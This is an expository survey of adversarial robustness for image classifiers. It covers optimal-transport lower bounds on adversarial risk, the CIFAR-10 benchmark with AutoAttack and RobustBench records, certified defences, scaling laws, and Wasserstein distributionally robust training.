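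The more familiar Wasserstein distances also give lower bounds. Pydi and Jog derive R* ≥ ½[1 − (W_p(P₋, P₊)/2ε)^p] but note that this bound is often too loose to use. If two classes differ only by a shift of exactly 2ε, the attacker can make them identical, so R* is 50%, but the bound is zero.

### When one class is more common

Now suppose minus inputs are T times as common as plus inputs, with T ≥ 1. Pydi and Jog show that the lowest adversarial risk becomes

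R* = (1/(T + 1)) · [ 1 − min over q of D_ε(q, P₊) ],

where q runs over the distributions that give no region more than T times its probability under P₋. There is now more minus mass than plus mass, and q describes the part of it that the attacker pairs with the plus class. At worst the attacker finds a partner for every plus input. The error is then 1/(T + 1), the share of the rarer class, which the learner can also get by always answering minus. With nine minus inputs for every plus input, no attack can push the lowest error above 10%.

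The minimax theorem survives this change. Outside Euclidean space, however, Pydi and Jog no longer guarantee that a hardest pair of distributions exists.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the minus and plus inputs are normally distributed with means −2 and 2, respectively, and standard deviation 1. The attacker can shift both classes towards each other by ε, which moves the means to −(2 − ε) and 2 − ε. For ε up to 2, the lowest ordinary error on the shifted distributions is Q(2 − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. A classifier with its boundary at 0 has exactly this adversarial risk, because under attack it misclassifies a plus input when that input starts below ε, which has probability Q(2 − ε). Since the two values match, the attack and the classifier are both optimal.

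| Radius ε | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 or more | 50% |

Beyond radius 2, the boundary at 0 is worse than always giving the same answer. At radius 3 its adversarial risk is 84%, while a classifier that always answers plus stays at 50%. If minus inputs are nine times as common as plus inputs, the best boundary moves even at smaller radii. It shifts from 0.55 without an attacker to 1.10 at radius 1, and the lowest error rises from 1.2% to 7.0%.

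The table also holds for spherical Gaussians in any number of dimensions, as long as the means are 4 apart and the attacker has an ℓ2 limit, because only the direction between the means matters. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the lowest error also depends on how the difference between the means is spread over the coordinates. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the attacker should move each coordinate of the mean toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. If 10,000 coordinates have means of ±0.02 each, the classes are still 4 apart in ℓ2 distance, but a change of 0.02 per coordinate makes them identical. If the whole difference lies in one coordinate, the same attacker raises the lowest error only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

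Mixed cases produce a trade-off between accuracy with and without an attacker. Suppose one coordinate has means of ±1.73, a hundred others have means of ±0.1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The classifier that is best without an attacker uses all the coordinates and has an error of 2.3%, which rises to 7.9% under attack. The most robust classifier ignores the hundred weak coordinates and has an error of 4.2% without an attacker and 5.1% with one. The weak coordinates improve accuracy only when there is no attacker, and Bhagoji and colleagues connect them to the non-robust features that other researchers found in image data.

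### Bounds on real images

When two classes have the same number of images, the transport problem again becomes a matching problem. The task is to list every pair of images from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other, then find the largest set of these pairs that uses no image twice. If each class has 2,000 images and the largest set has 400 pairs, every classifier gets at least 400 of the 4,000 images wrong under attack, an error of at least 10%.

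Bhagoji and colleagues did this with 2,000 training images from each of two classes in each of three standard datasets: threes and sevens from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. They compared the bounds with the errors of adversarially trained networks on the same images, under a projected gradient attack with an ℓ2 limit.

| Images | Network | Accuracy without attack | ℓ2 radius beyond which training failed |
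|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Even at radii where training worked, the networks had a higher error than the bound. The gap grew with the radius and was especially large on CIFAR-10, although the attacker needs a much larger radius there than on the other two collections to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. The cats and horses are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but training did not find it. A stronger attack might widen the gap.

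Under an ℓ∞ limit, the bounds barely constrain a classifier's error. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound stays at or near zero until ε = 0.5, half of a pixel's full range, where the attacker can turn every image the same grey. For CIFAR-10, it becomes positive only above 0.2, while defences at the time had worked only up to 0.1. Pydi and Jog did the same for cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and found a bound of zero for radii as large as 40/255, five times the limit in the usual benchmark.

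### From a sample to the population

A lower bound on error computed from a sample of images is exact for that sample. Some classifier could reach that error on those images under attack, so a network with a higher error on them has room to improve. Whether the bound also applies to new images depends on the size of the sample.

A positive bound carries over, with a margin for chance. Any fixed classifier has, on average, the same risk on a random sample as on the population. A learner who picks the best classifier after seeing the sample can only do better than that, so the lowest error on the sample is on average no higher than the lowest error on the population. Exchanging one of n independently drawn examples changes the sample value by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality then gives

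probability( sample value > population value + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With 4,000 images and t = 0.03, the right side is below 0.001, so a bound of 10% on such a sample would be strong evidence that the population value is at least 7%.

A sample bound of zero is almost no evidence about the population. If both classes followed the same continuous distribution, every classifier would have an error of 50% on new data even without an attacker. But the sampled points would almost surely all be different, and for a small enough ε the attacker could not move any two of them to the same point, so the sample bound would be zero. Because images have thousands of pixel values, a few thousand images leave most of the space of possible images empty. The bound of zero at 40/255 therefore shows that some classifier withstands the attack on the training images, but not that one withstands it on new photographs.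 Pydi and Jog consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier against very strong attacks.

They tried to fill the gaps by placing a Gaussian cloud around each training image. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 3, this raised the bound from zero to 25%. But the standard deviation of the clouds was half the average distance between images of the two classes. For two clouds at that average distance, the overlap causes an error of 15.9% even without an attacker. The 25% is a valid limit for classifying images with this much added noise, but it is weak evidence about clean photographs.

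*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of the class distributions. These bounds apply directly to the population, but only if the assumed geometry is right, which is hard to check for photographs.

### Three or more classes

With two classes, every conflict is between a pair of inputs, but with more classes, three or more inputs can conflict at the same point. Suppose three images from three different classes all lie at distance 2 from each other. Below radius 1, the attacker cannot move any two of them to the same point. Between 1 and about 1.15, the attacker can move any two to the same point, but not all three. From about 1.15 on, the attacker can move all three to the center of the triangle they form.

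Once any two of the three images can be perturbed to a common point, a classifier that gives a single answer at each point gets at most one of the three right, so its error is at least 67%. A randomized classifier can lower the expected error to 50%. At each point that two of the images can reach, it gives each of their labels with probability ½, so every image has a 50% chance of a correct answer. Once all three images can reach the same point, the probabilities of their labels there add up to at most 1, and the lowest error is 67% for both kinds of classifier. With two classes, randomizing never reduces the lowest achievable error.

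*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) turns this into a general method. It records every group of examples that can meet at a common point in a "conflict hypergraph", a network whose links can join more than two examples. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier answers correctly on example v under the worst attack, and p_v the weight of that example. The lowest error is the solution of a linear program:

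minimize 1 − Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over each group that can meet.

The number of groups can grow very quickly, so the paper also gives bounds that are easier to compute. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints and so gives a lower bound. Combining the results for pairs of classes also gives a lower bound. An upper bound comes from generalizing the Caro-Wei bound, a classical estimate in graph theory.

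Pydi and Jog suggested in 2019 that multimarginal optimal transport, which couples more than two distributions at once, might handle several classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim developed this approach in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, using one distribution for each class.

### Whether training leads to the best classifier

These results all concern the 0-or-1 loss, but networks are trained on smooth substitutes such as cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computes the lowest adversarial cross-entropy for two classes. It keeps the linear program's constraints, with pairs as the only groups, and changes the objective to −Σ p_v log q_v. In the toy data at ε = 0.5, the optimum gives the points −0.6 and 0.4 a probability of ½ each, and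 the lowest cross-entropy is ½ log 2, or about 0.35.

For the two Gaussians and a radius below 2, the smooth loss leads to the right classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the optimal score is linear. In one dimension it is f(x) = 2(2 − ε)x. The classifier outputs plus when f(x) is positive, so the boundary is correctly at 0.

At radius 3, however, a classifier can have nearly the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy and still make more errors than one that ignores its input. For the score f(x) = ax with positive a, the adversarial cross-entropy falls towards log 2, about 0.69, as a shrinks to zero. No classifier can get below that, because the attacker can make the two classes identical. But the boundary is at 0 for every positive a, so the error stays at 84%, while always answering plus would give 50%.

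A loss is called adversarially consistent if this can never happen: whenever the adversarial loss approaches its minimum, the adversarial error approaches its minimum too. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give an exact test for two classes. Write the label as y = ±1 and the loss as φ(y·f(x)), where φ is continuous and falls towards zero as the score favours the correct label more strongly. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution exactly when

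inf over α of ½[ φ(α) + φ(−α) ] < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss at a score of zero. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets it, because the average of a convex function's values at α and −α is never below its value at 0. This rules out the cross-entropy and the hinge loss, both of which are consistent without an attacker.

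The ramp loss meets the condition. It equals 1 for scores on the wrong side, falls linearly to 0 at a margin ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Committing gives an average loss of ½, while staying undecided gives a loss of 1. With the ramp loss, the adversarial error is no further above its minimum than the adversarial loss is above its own minimum. However, the ramp is flat for badly misclassified inputs, so the gradient there gives no direction for improvement.

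Frank later showed that, under mild conditions on the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique. For the Gaussians at radius 2, every boundary on the line has an adversarial risk of 50%, and beyond that radius always answering plus and always answering minus tie for best. Below radius 2 there is a single best boundary, and minimizing the cross-entropy finds it.

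Consistency describes only the limit and doesn't bound the error when the loss is merely close to its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives such bounds, which are tightest when few attacked inputs have a label that is close to a coin flip. If some classifier can reach zero adversarial error, a simple argument is enough. Every mistake has a loss of at least φ(0), so the adversarial error is at most the adversarial loss divided by φ(0). For cross-entropy, φ(0) = log 2, so a loss of 0.07 guarantees an error of about 10% or less. Inconsistency therefore cannot explain a high training error on images where the lower bound on the error is zero.

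Experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 also suggest that the choice of loss is only part of the problem. Trained networks came closer to the lowest possible cross-entropy than to the lowest possible error, so the choice of loss seems to explain some of the excess error. But the networks did not reach the lowest cross-entropy either, and this gap grew with the radius. Changing the network's architecture helped narrow the gap, while changing its activation function made almost no difference. For some radii, training on the optimal probabilities q_v instead of hard labels improved results further, including on images outside the training set.

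## CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of at most 8/255

Since 2017, researchers have compared defences against attacks of a fixed maximum size mainly on one task, in which a network classifies photographs from CIFAR-10 after an attacker has changed each colour value by at most 8/255. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes such as cat, horse, ship and truck. Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

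A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker can change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Even if the attacker uses only whole numbers, most values have 17 options, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a typical image. If every value changes by the full 8, then on a scale from 0 to 1 the image moves a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

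The uncertainty set is the W∞ ball of radius 8/255, where the distance between images is the ℓ∞ distance and the distance between different labels is infinite. For a benchmark score, the centre of the ball is the distribution that puts weight 1/10,000 on each test image. A network's true robust accuracy is its accuracy on the worst distribution in this ball. The scores below don't measure robustness to an attacker whose changes are limited only on average.

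### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Nobody can search 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, so researchers run attacks and count the test images that the model still classifies correctly. The standard test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are projected gradient attacks that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy. The other lowers the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by the spread of the scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers or this ratio, but it makes the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanish. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It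 needs only the network's outputs, so it still works where the gradients that the other three rely on are misleading.

The resulting score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the perturbation set may contain a harmful version of an image that all four attacks miss. In terms of distributions, the attacks find one member of the W∞ ball, and the worst member lowers accuracy at least as much. The difference can be large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network whose accuracy at the same radius is 51.31% under 50 projected gradient steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

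AutoAttack can also miss harmful images, particularly when a defence has an unusual design. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that has collected AutoAttack scores since 2020, does not require adaptive attacks, which are built after studying a particular defence, because they take a lot of time and cannot be standardized. Its maintainers instead restrict the kinds of model they accept. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, as they explain in the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, and record the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

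AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the evaluation researchers widely consider most reliable.

### The record since 2017

An ordinary network on an early version of the leaderboard classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and none under AutoAttack. The first CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.14% and 44.04%. The main steps since then are these:

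| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training on the original images | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of images from a diffusion model | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Changes to the network's architecture | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 73.71% |

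Extra training data made much of the difference. Adding photographs to the training set raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% for the same type of network in a 2020 study by Sven Gowal and co-authors. Suitable photographs are scarce, so researchers began to generate images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. Once trained, a diffusion model can produce as many new images as computing time allows. Zekai Wang and co-authors used such images for the first 2023 result.

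Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million samples, so many of the generated images were used more than once. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026.

A later defence called MeanSparse does not beat this record, although AutoAttack first gave it 75.28%. MeanSparse takes the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small deviations of internal values from their mean. This operation maps a range of values to a single value, so its gradient is zero on that range and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. A known remedy is to run the network unchanged but compute the gradient as if a smooth operation replaced this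 one. With this change, the two projected gradient attacks reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, the figure RobustBench now lists. That is 0.61 points below the score of the network without MeanSparse.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model and still gives the old figure of 75.28% for its accuracy.

Other defences have done far worse under standard attacks. Of the 45 on the early leaderboard, four were left with less than 2% accuracy, including one with 0%.

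### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an image alters the network's answer. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with such a proof, and no future attack can lower it. The network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy measured under attack.

One way to get a certificate is to pass ranges through the network instead of numbers. The first layer takes a range for each colour value, for example 120 to 136, and returns a range for each of its outputs. Each later layer does the same, up to the final scores. If the correct class's range lies entirely above the range of every other class, no attack can succeed. The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores that the same pixel affects many units. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always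 0, but subtracting the range 0 to 1 from itself gives the range −1 to 1. Images can therefore fail the test even though no attack on them exists.

Another approach builds the guarantee into the architecture, so that no score can change by more than the ℓ∞ distance the input moves. An attack of radius ε can then lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε, so a correct prediction is certified if its score leads by more than 2ε. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and co-authors used a network of this kind, SortNet, to certify about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only about 55%.

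Methods that certify a Euclidean distance have particular trouble here, because they need a radius of 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255 per value. That is more than three times the radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for its Euclidean leaderboard.

Much of the gap between 40% and 73.71% comes from the networks themselves. Networks designed to make proofs easy classify fewer images correctly even without perturbations, and the most accurate networks are too large and irregular for tight proofs. The leaderboard covers only measured robustness, so a better attack could still lower the record.

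### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether more computation alone would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The FID ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst.

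Their networks minimized a loss called TRADES, which is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image plus a penalty, here with weight 5, on how much the output changes under attack. For a network with N parameters and a training set of D images, they fitted the test loss by

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. The third is a floor that depends only on image quality. A straight line then converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack, which usually gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack:

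accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

With perfect images and no limit on N or D, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the lowest achievable loss is 0.56, which corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 84% on the same line.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with the product of parameters and images, so halving the distance to the ceiling takes about 370 times as much.

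Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times as many as the record network used, and would take 25,000 of the graphics processors that data centres used in 2024 about 3,000 years.

The law was useful at realistic training budgets. According to the law, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget reached 71.59%, nearly a percentage point more. The law also predicted the loss on two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it.

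Its ceiling is much less certain, because it extrapolates far beyond any training run. A second formula, in which poor images can limit the benefit of more data, also fits the runs well. Its floor with perfect images is 0.52, which the same line converts to 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one way of training them, so a different method could have a different ceiling. The theoretical lower bounds on error don't explain a ceiling of 90% either, since they are zero on the training images at this radius.

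### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Their record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked versions of these images, said whether they were confident, and then classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

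The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling of the scaling law. GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the correct label or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like a dog. The others showed nothing that viewers could clearly recognize. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

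The result is plausible because Guy Gaziv and co-authors had already found in 2023 that attacks mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust. An attack on a robust network has to make the image resemble another class, while a fragile network fails after changes that mean nothing to a person. As training methods improve, the assumption that attacks leave the correct label unchanged may therefore become less accurate on this benchmark. Attacks used during training sometimes produce ambiguous images too, and the loss then penalizes the network for a reasonable answer.

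The count of 727 is a rough estimate. All three viewers belonged to the research team, and the images are so small that some are hard to recognize even without an attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%, so it got 632 of the 2,629 wrong before the attack. Some of the 727 may be among these 632, and an image that nobody could recognize would count as invalid even though the attack did not make it unrecognizable.

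The agreement between the human average and the ceiling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks targeted the network, not the people. The 90.46% figure therefore does not measure human robustness. An attacker who could search for changes that mislead a particular person might fool that person more often. Bartoldson and colleagues say only that the figure indicates how many images still match their label.

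They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. That would be awkward to maintain because the attacked images depend on the network under attack, so people would have to check a new set of images for each new network.

A smaller radius would leave fewer images in doubt, but it would also make the task easier. Accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% a classifier gets by giving every image the same label.

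### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%. For the 41 models with an exact architectural match, the average difference was 7.92 points.

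The ten most robust models did better, at 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to that network, at 4.27 points. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the average difference from an ordinary network with a matched architecture is 17.47 points.

Researchers disagree about whether robust classifiers must be less accurate on unperturbed images. Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors argued in 2018 that this loss can be unavoidable, because a robust classifier has to ignore weak but useful features, as in the Gaussian example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones.

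Yao-Yuan Yang and co-authors replied in 2020 that images of different classes in standard datasets lie more than 2ε apart. A classifier could then be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off between the two would come from training methods that fail to find one.

Results so far offer some support for the second view. Extra photographs raised the robust accuracy of Gowal's network by 8.7 points and its accuracy on unaltered images from 85.29% to 91.10%. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points, while the record models' accuracy on unaltered images rose by 6.5 points. If the two kinds of accuracy were in direct conflict at these levels, raising one would have lowered the other. Some of the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered images must therefore be due to too little data or unsuitable training.

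It is still an open question whether all of it does. Yang and co-authors measured distances between images in a sample. Like the lower bounds of zero on training images, these distances are weak evidence about the population. Their argument also shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 images. Tsipras and co-authors proved a conflict for a distribution they constructed, and nobody knows how closely photographs resemble it.

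### The price in training time

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack at every step. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one pass is one calculation of the network's output. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the output and two to compute how the parameters should change. In their method, ten attack steps take about 20 forward passes, and computing the output on the unaltered image, which the attack uses for comparison, takes one more. The TRADES loss and its gradient add six. The total is about 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step, not counting the extra compute for the larger networks and data sets that high scores require.

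Training against a single-step attack avoids most of this computation but can fail abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network stays accurate on unaltered images and under the single-step attack, but its accuracy under stronger attacks drops to almost zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives an example at radius 12/255, where a network trained with the fast gradient sign method has 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

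*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) makes fast training more reliable, though its accuracy is still well below the record. It adds a safeguard to a fast method that had collapsed in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record holder, averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method did better, and it needed several times as much computation.

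## A limit on the average change across the data

With a fixed limit on every input, an attacker leaves much of the allowed change unused. In the toy data at radius 0.5, for instance, the attacker gains nothing by moving −2 or 3. If the limit applies to the average change instead, the attacker can leave such points alone and make larger changes to points that are easier to push across the decision boundary.

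This attacker can reach any distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε, which is a Wasserstein ball of finite order p around P. If every point moves by at most ε, the average p-th power of the distances is at most ε^p, so this ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius. Staib and Jegelka point out that a model's worst expected loss over the ball is therefore at least its adversarial risk. At a fixed radius, the W₁ ball is the largest because W_p never decreases as p increases.

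### Four points and one budget

The attacker has to move a point across 0 to change the classifier's answer. The table shows how much of the budget the attacker uses to move the whole quarter of the mass at each point across 0. Under W₁ this amount is a quarter of the distance, and the budget is 0.5. Under W₂ it is a quarter of the squared distance, and the budget is 0.5² = 0.25.

| Point | Distance to a wrong answer | Cost under W₁ | Cost under W₂ |
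|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that finding the worst error on finitely many points is a fractional knapsack problem. The attacker first moves the points that need the least change to be misclassified and continues until the average change reaches the limit, if necessary moving only part of the last point's mass.

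Under W₁, moving the points at 0.4 and −0.6 far enough to be misclassified uses 0.25 of the budget. The remaining 0.25 is enough to move half of the mass at −2, so the error is 25% + 25% + 12.5% = 62.5%. Under W₂, moving the first two points uses 0.13, and the remaining 0.12 is enough to move 12% of the mass at −2, so the error is 53%. The attacker can only get arbitrarily close to these values, because the points at −0.6 and −2 have to end up just above 0. The pointwise attacker reached an error of 25%. Against both average budgets, a classifier that always answers plus would do better than this one, since its error stays at 50% as long as labels are fixed.

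The attacker can now gain by splitting a point and moving only part of its mass, which never helped under a fixed limit. If all the mass at −2 had to stay together, moving it would exceed the limit, and the W₁ attacker would stop at 50%. Only the last point needs splitting, so with n equally weighted examples the gain is at most 1/n. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound, also proportional to 1/n, for losses with a limited slope.

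As p grows, long moves count so heavily toward the average that the attacker approaches the pointwise attacker, though slowly. On the toy data, the worst error at radius 0.5 is still 40.7% for p = 10 and 27.6% for p = 20.

The two attackers also differ at small radii. A pointwise attacker with radius 0.1 cannot harm the toy classifier, but a W₁ attacker with the same radius can move all the mass at 0.4 across the boundary. Shifting the boundary to −0.1, halfway between −0.6 and 0.4, reduces the error from 25% to 20%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove more generally that, for finite data and a small enough W₁ radius, the best classifier is the one with the largest margin among those that make the fewest mistakes without an attacker.

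### The price of moving an input

For other losses, and for data sets with many examples, it helps to replace the budget with a penalty. Write c(x, x′) for the transport cost of moving x to x′, and ρ for the attacker's limit on the average transport cost. A W₁ ball of radius ε has c = d and ρ = ε, and a W₂ ball has c = d² and ρ = ε². Earlier formulas used γ for a coupling, but from here on γ is the penalty per unit of transport cost, and π is a coupling.

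An attacker who pays this price at an input x can gain at most

φ_γ(θ, x, y) = sup over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ·c(x, x′) ].

The duality result equates the worst loss under a budget with the best bound that any price gives:

sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[ φ_γ(θ, x, y) ] }.

One direction takes a single line. Let π be any coupling that keeps labels fixed and has an average cost of at most ρ. Then γ(ρ − E_π[c]) is not negative, so adding it cannot lower the loss:

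E_π[ L(θ, x′, y) ] ≤ γρ + E_π[ L(θ, x′, y) − γ·c(x, x′) ] ≤ γρ + E_P[ φ_γ(θ, x, y) ].

This holds for every γ, so every price gives a valid upper bound.

For the other direction, let V(r) be the worst expected loss when the budget is r, and suppose it is finite. An attacker can mix two couplings by tossing a coin, which averages both their costs and their losses, so V is concave. It also never falls as r grows. A concave function lies below a straight line that touches it at ρ, provided ρ is positive. If γ* is the slope of that line, then V(r) ≤ V(ρ) + γ*(r − ρ) for every r. Any coupling with cost r therefore has

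E_π[ L(θ, x′, y) ] − γ*r ≤ V(ρ) − γ*ρ.

Without a limit on the average change, the attacker can choose a near-best x′ for each input separately, bringing the left side arbitrarily close to E_P[φ_γ*]. Hence γ*ρ + E_P[φ_γ*] ≤ V(ρ), and γ* attains the minimum. Sinha and colleagues use a similar argument from convex analysis to prove the result for continuous losses and cost functions.

For the 0-or-1 loss, φ_γ is max(0, 1 − γD), where D is the lowest cost of causing a wrong answer at x. This confirms both toy results. For W₁, the best price is 0.5:

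0.5 × 0.5 + ¼ (0.8 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) = 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625.

For W₂, the budget is 0.25 and the best price is 0.25:

0.25 × 0.25 + ¼ (0.96 + 0.91 + 0 + 0) = 0.0625 + 0.4675 = 0.53.

The optimal multiplier is the extra error that the attacker could cause with one more unit of budget. Under both W₁ and W₂, the attacker would spend that unit on inputs at −2, where moving a unit of mass uses 2 units of budget under W₁ and 4 under W₂. Once the multiplier is known, the attacker can decide about each input separately. Under W₁, with a multiplier of 0.5, the attacker moves every input less than 2 from the boundary, leaves those further away, and chooses at random whether to move those at exactly 2.

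### Training at a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues base their training method on this separation. They fix γ in advance, give up control over ρ, and minimize the average of φ_γ over the training examples. With the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, a large enough γ makes each attack easy to compute.

Suppose the gradient ∇ₓL changes by at most K per unit of distance as the input moves. Along any straight line, the loss then curves upwards by at most K, while the penalty −γ‖x′ − x‖² curves downwards by 2γ. If 2γ is larger than K, their sum curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches that peak at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > K because their theory allows any cost with a curvature of at least 1, whereas the squared distance has a curvature of 2.

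K must be finite, which rules out ReLU units because their gradient jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth substitutes such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), whose gradient changes gradually. The argument also fails for the ℓ∞ distance, however large the penalty, because the square of that distance does not curve in every direction.

Each training step draws an example (x, y), starts the attack at x̂ = x, and repeats the update

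x̂ ← x̂ + η·[ ∇ₓL(θ, x̂, y) − 2γ(x̂ − x) ].

The first term in the brackets raises the loss and the second pulls the attack back towards the original input. This pull takes the place of the projection in the projected gradient attack. After the last update, the method adjusts the parameters on the attacked example:

θ ← θ − α·∇_θL(θ, x̂, y).

Because there is only one peak, the gradient of φ_γ with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at that peak. Adversarial training with a hard limit has no such guarantee for ordinary networks. Training with Sinha and colleagues' implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

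The convergence result concerns F(θ) = E_P[φ_γ(θ, x, y)]. With a suitable constant step size, T training steps satisfy

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ·√(8MΔ/T) + 2B²δ/(γ − K).

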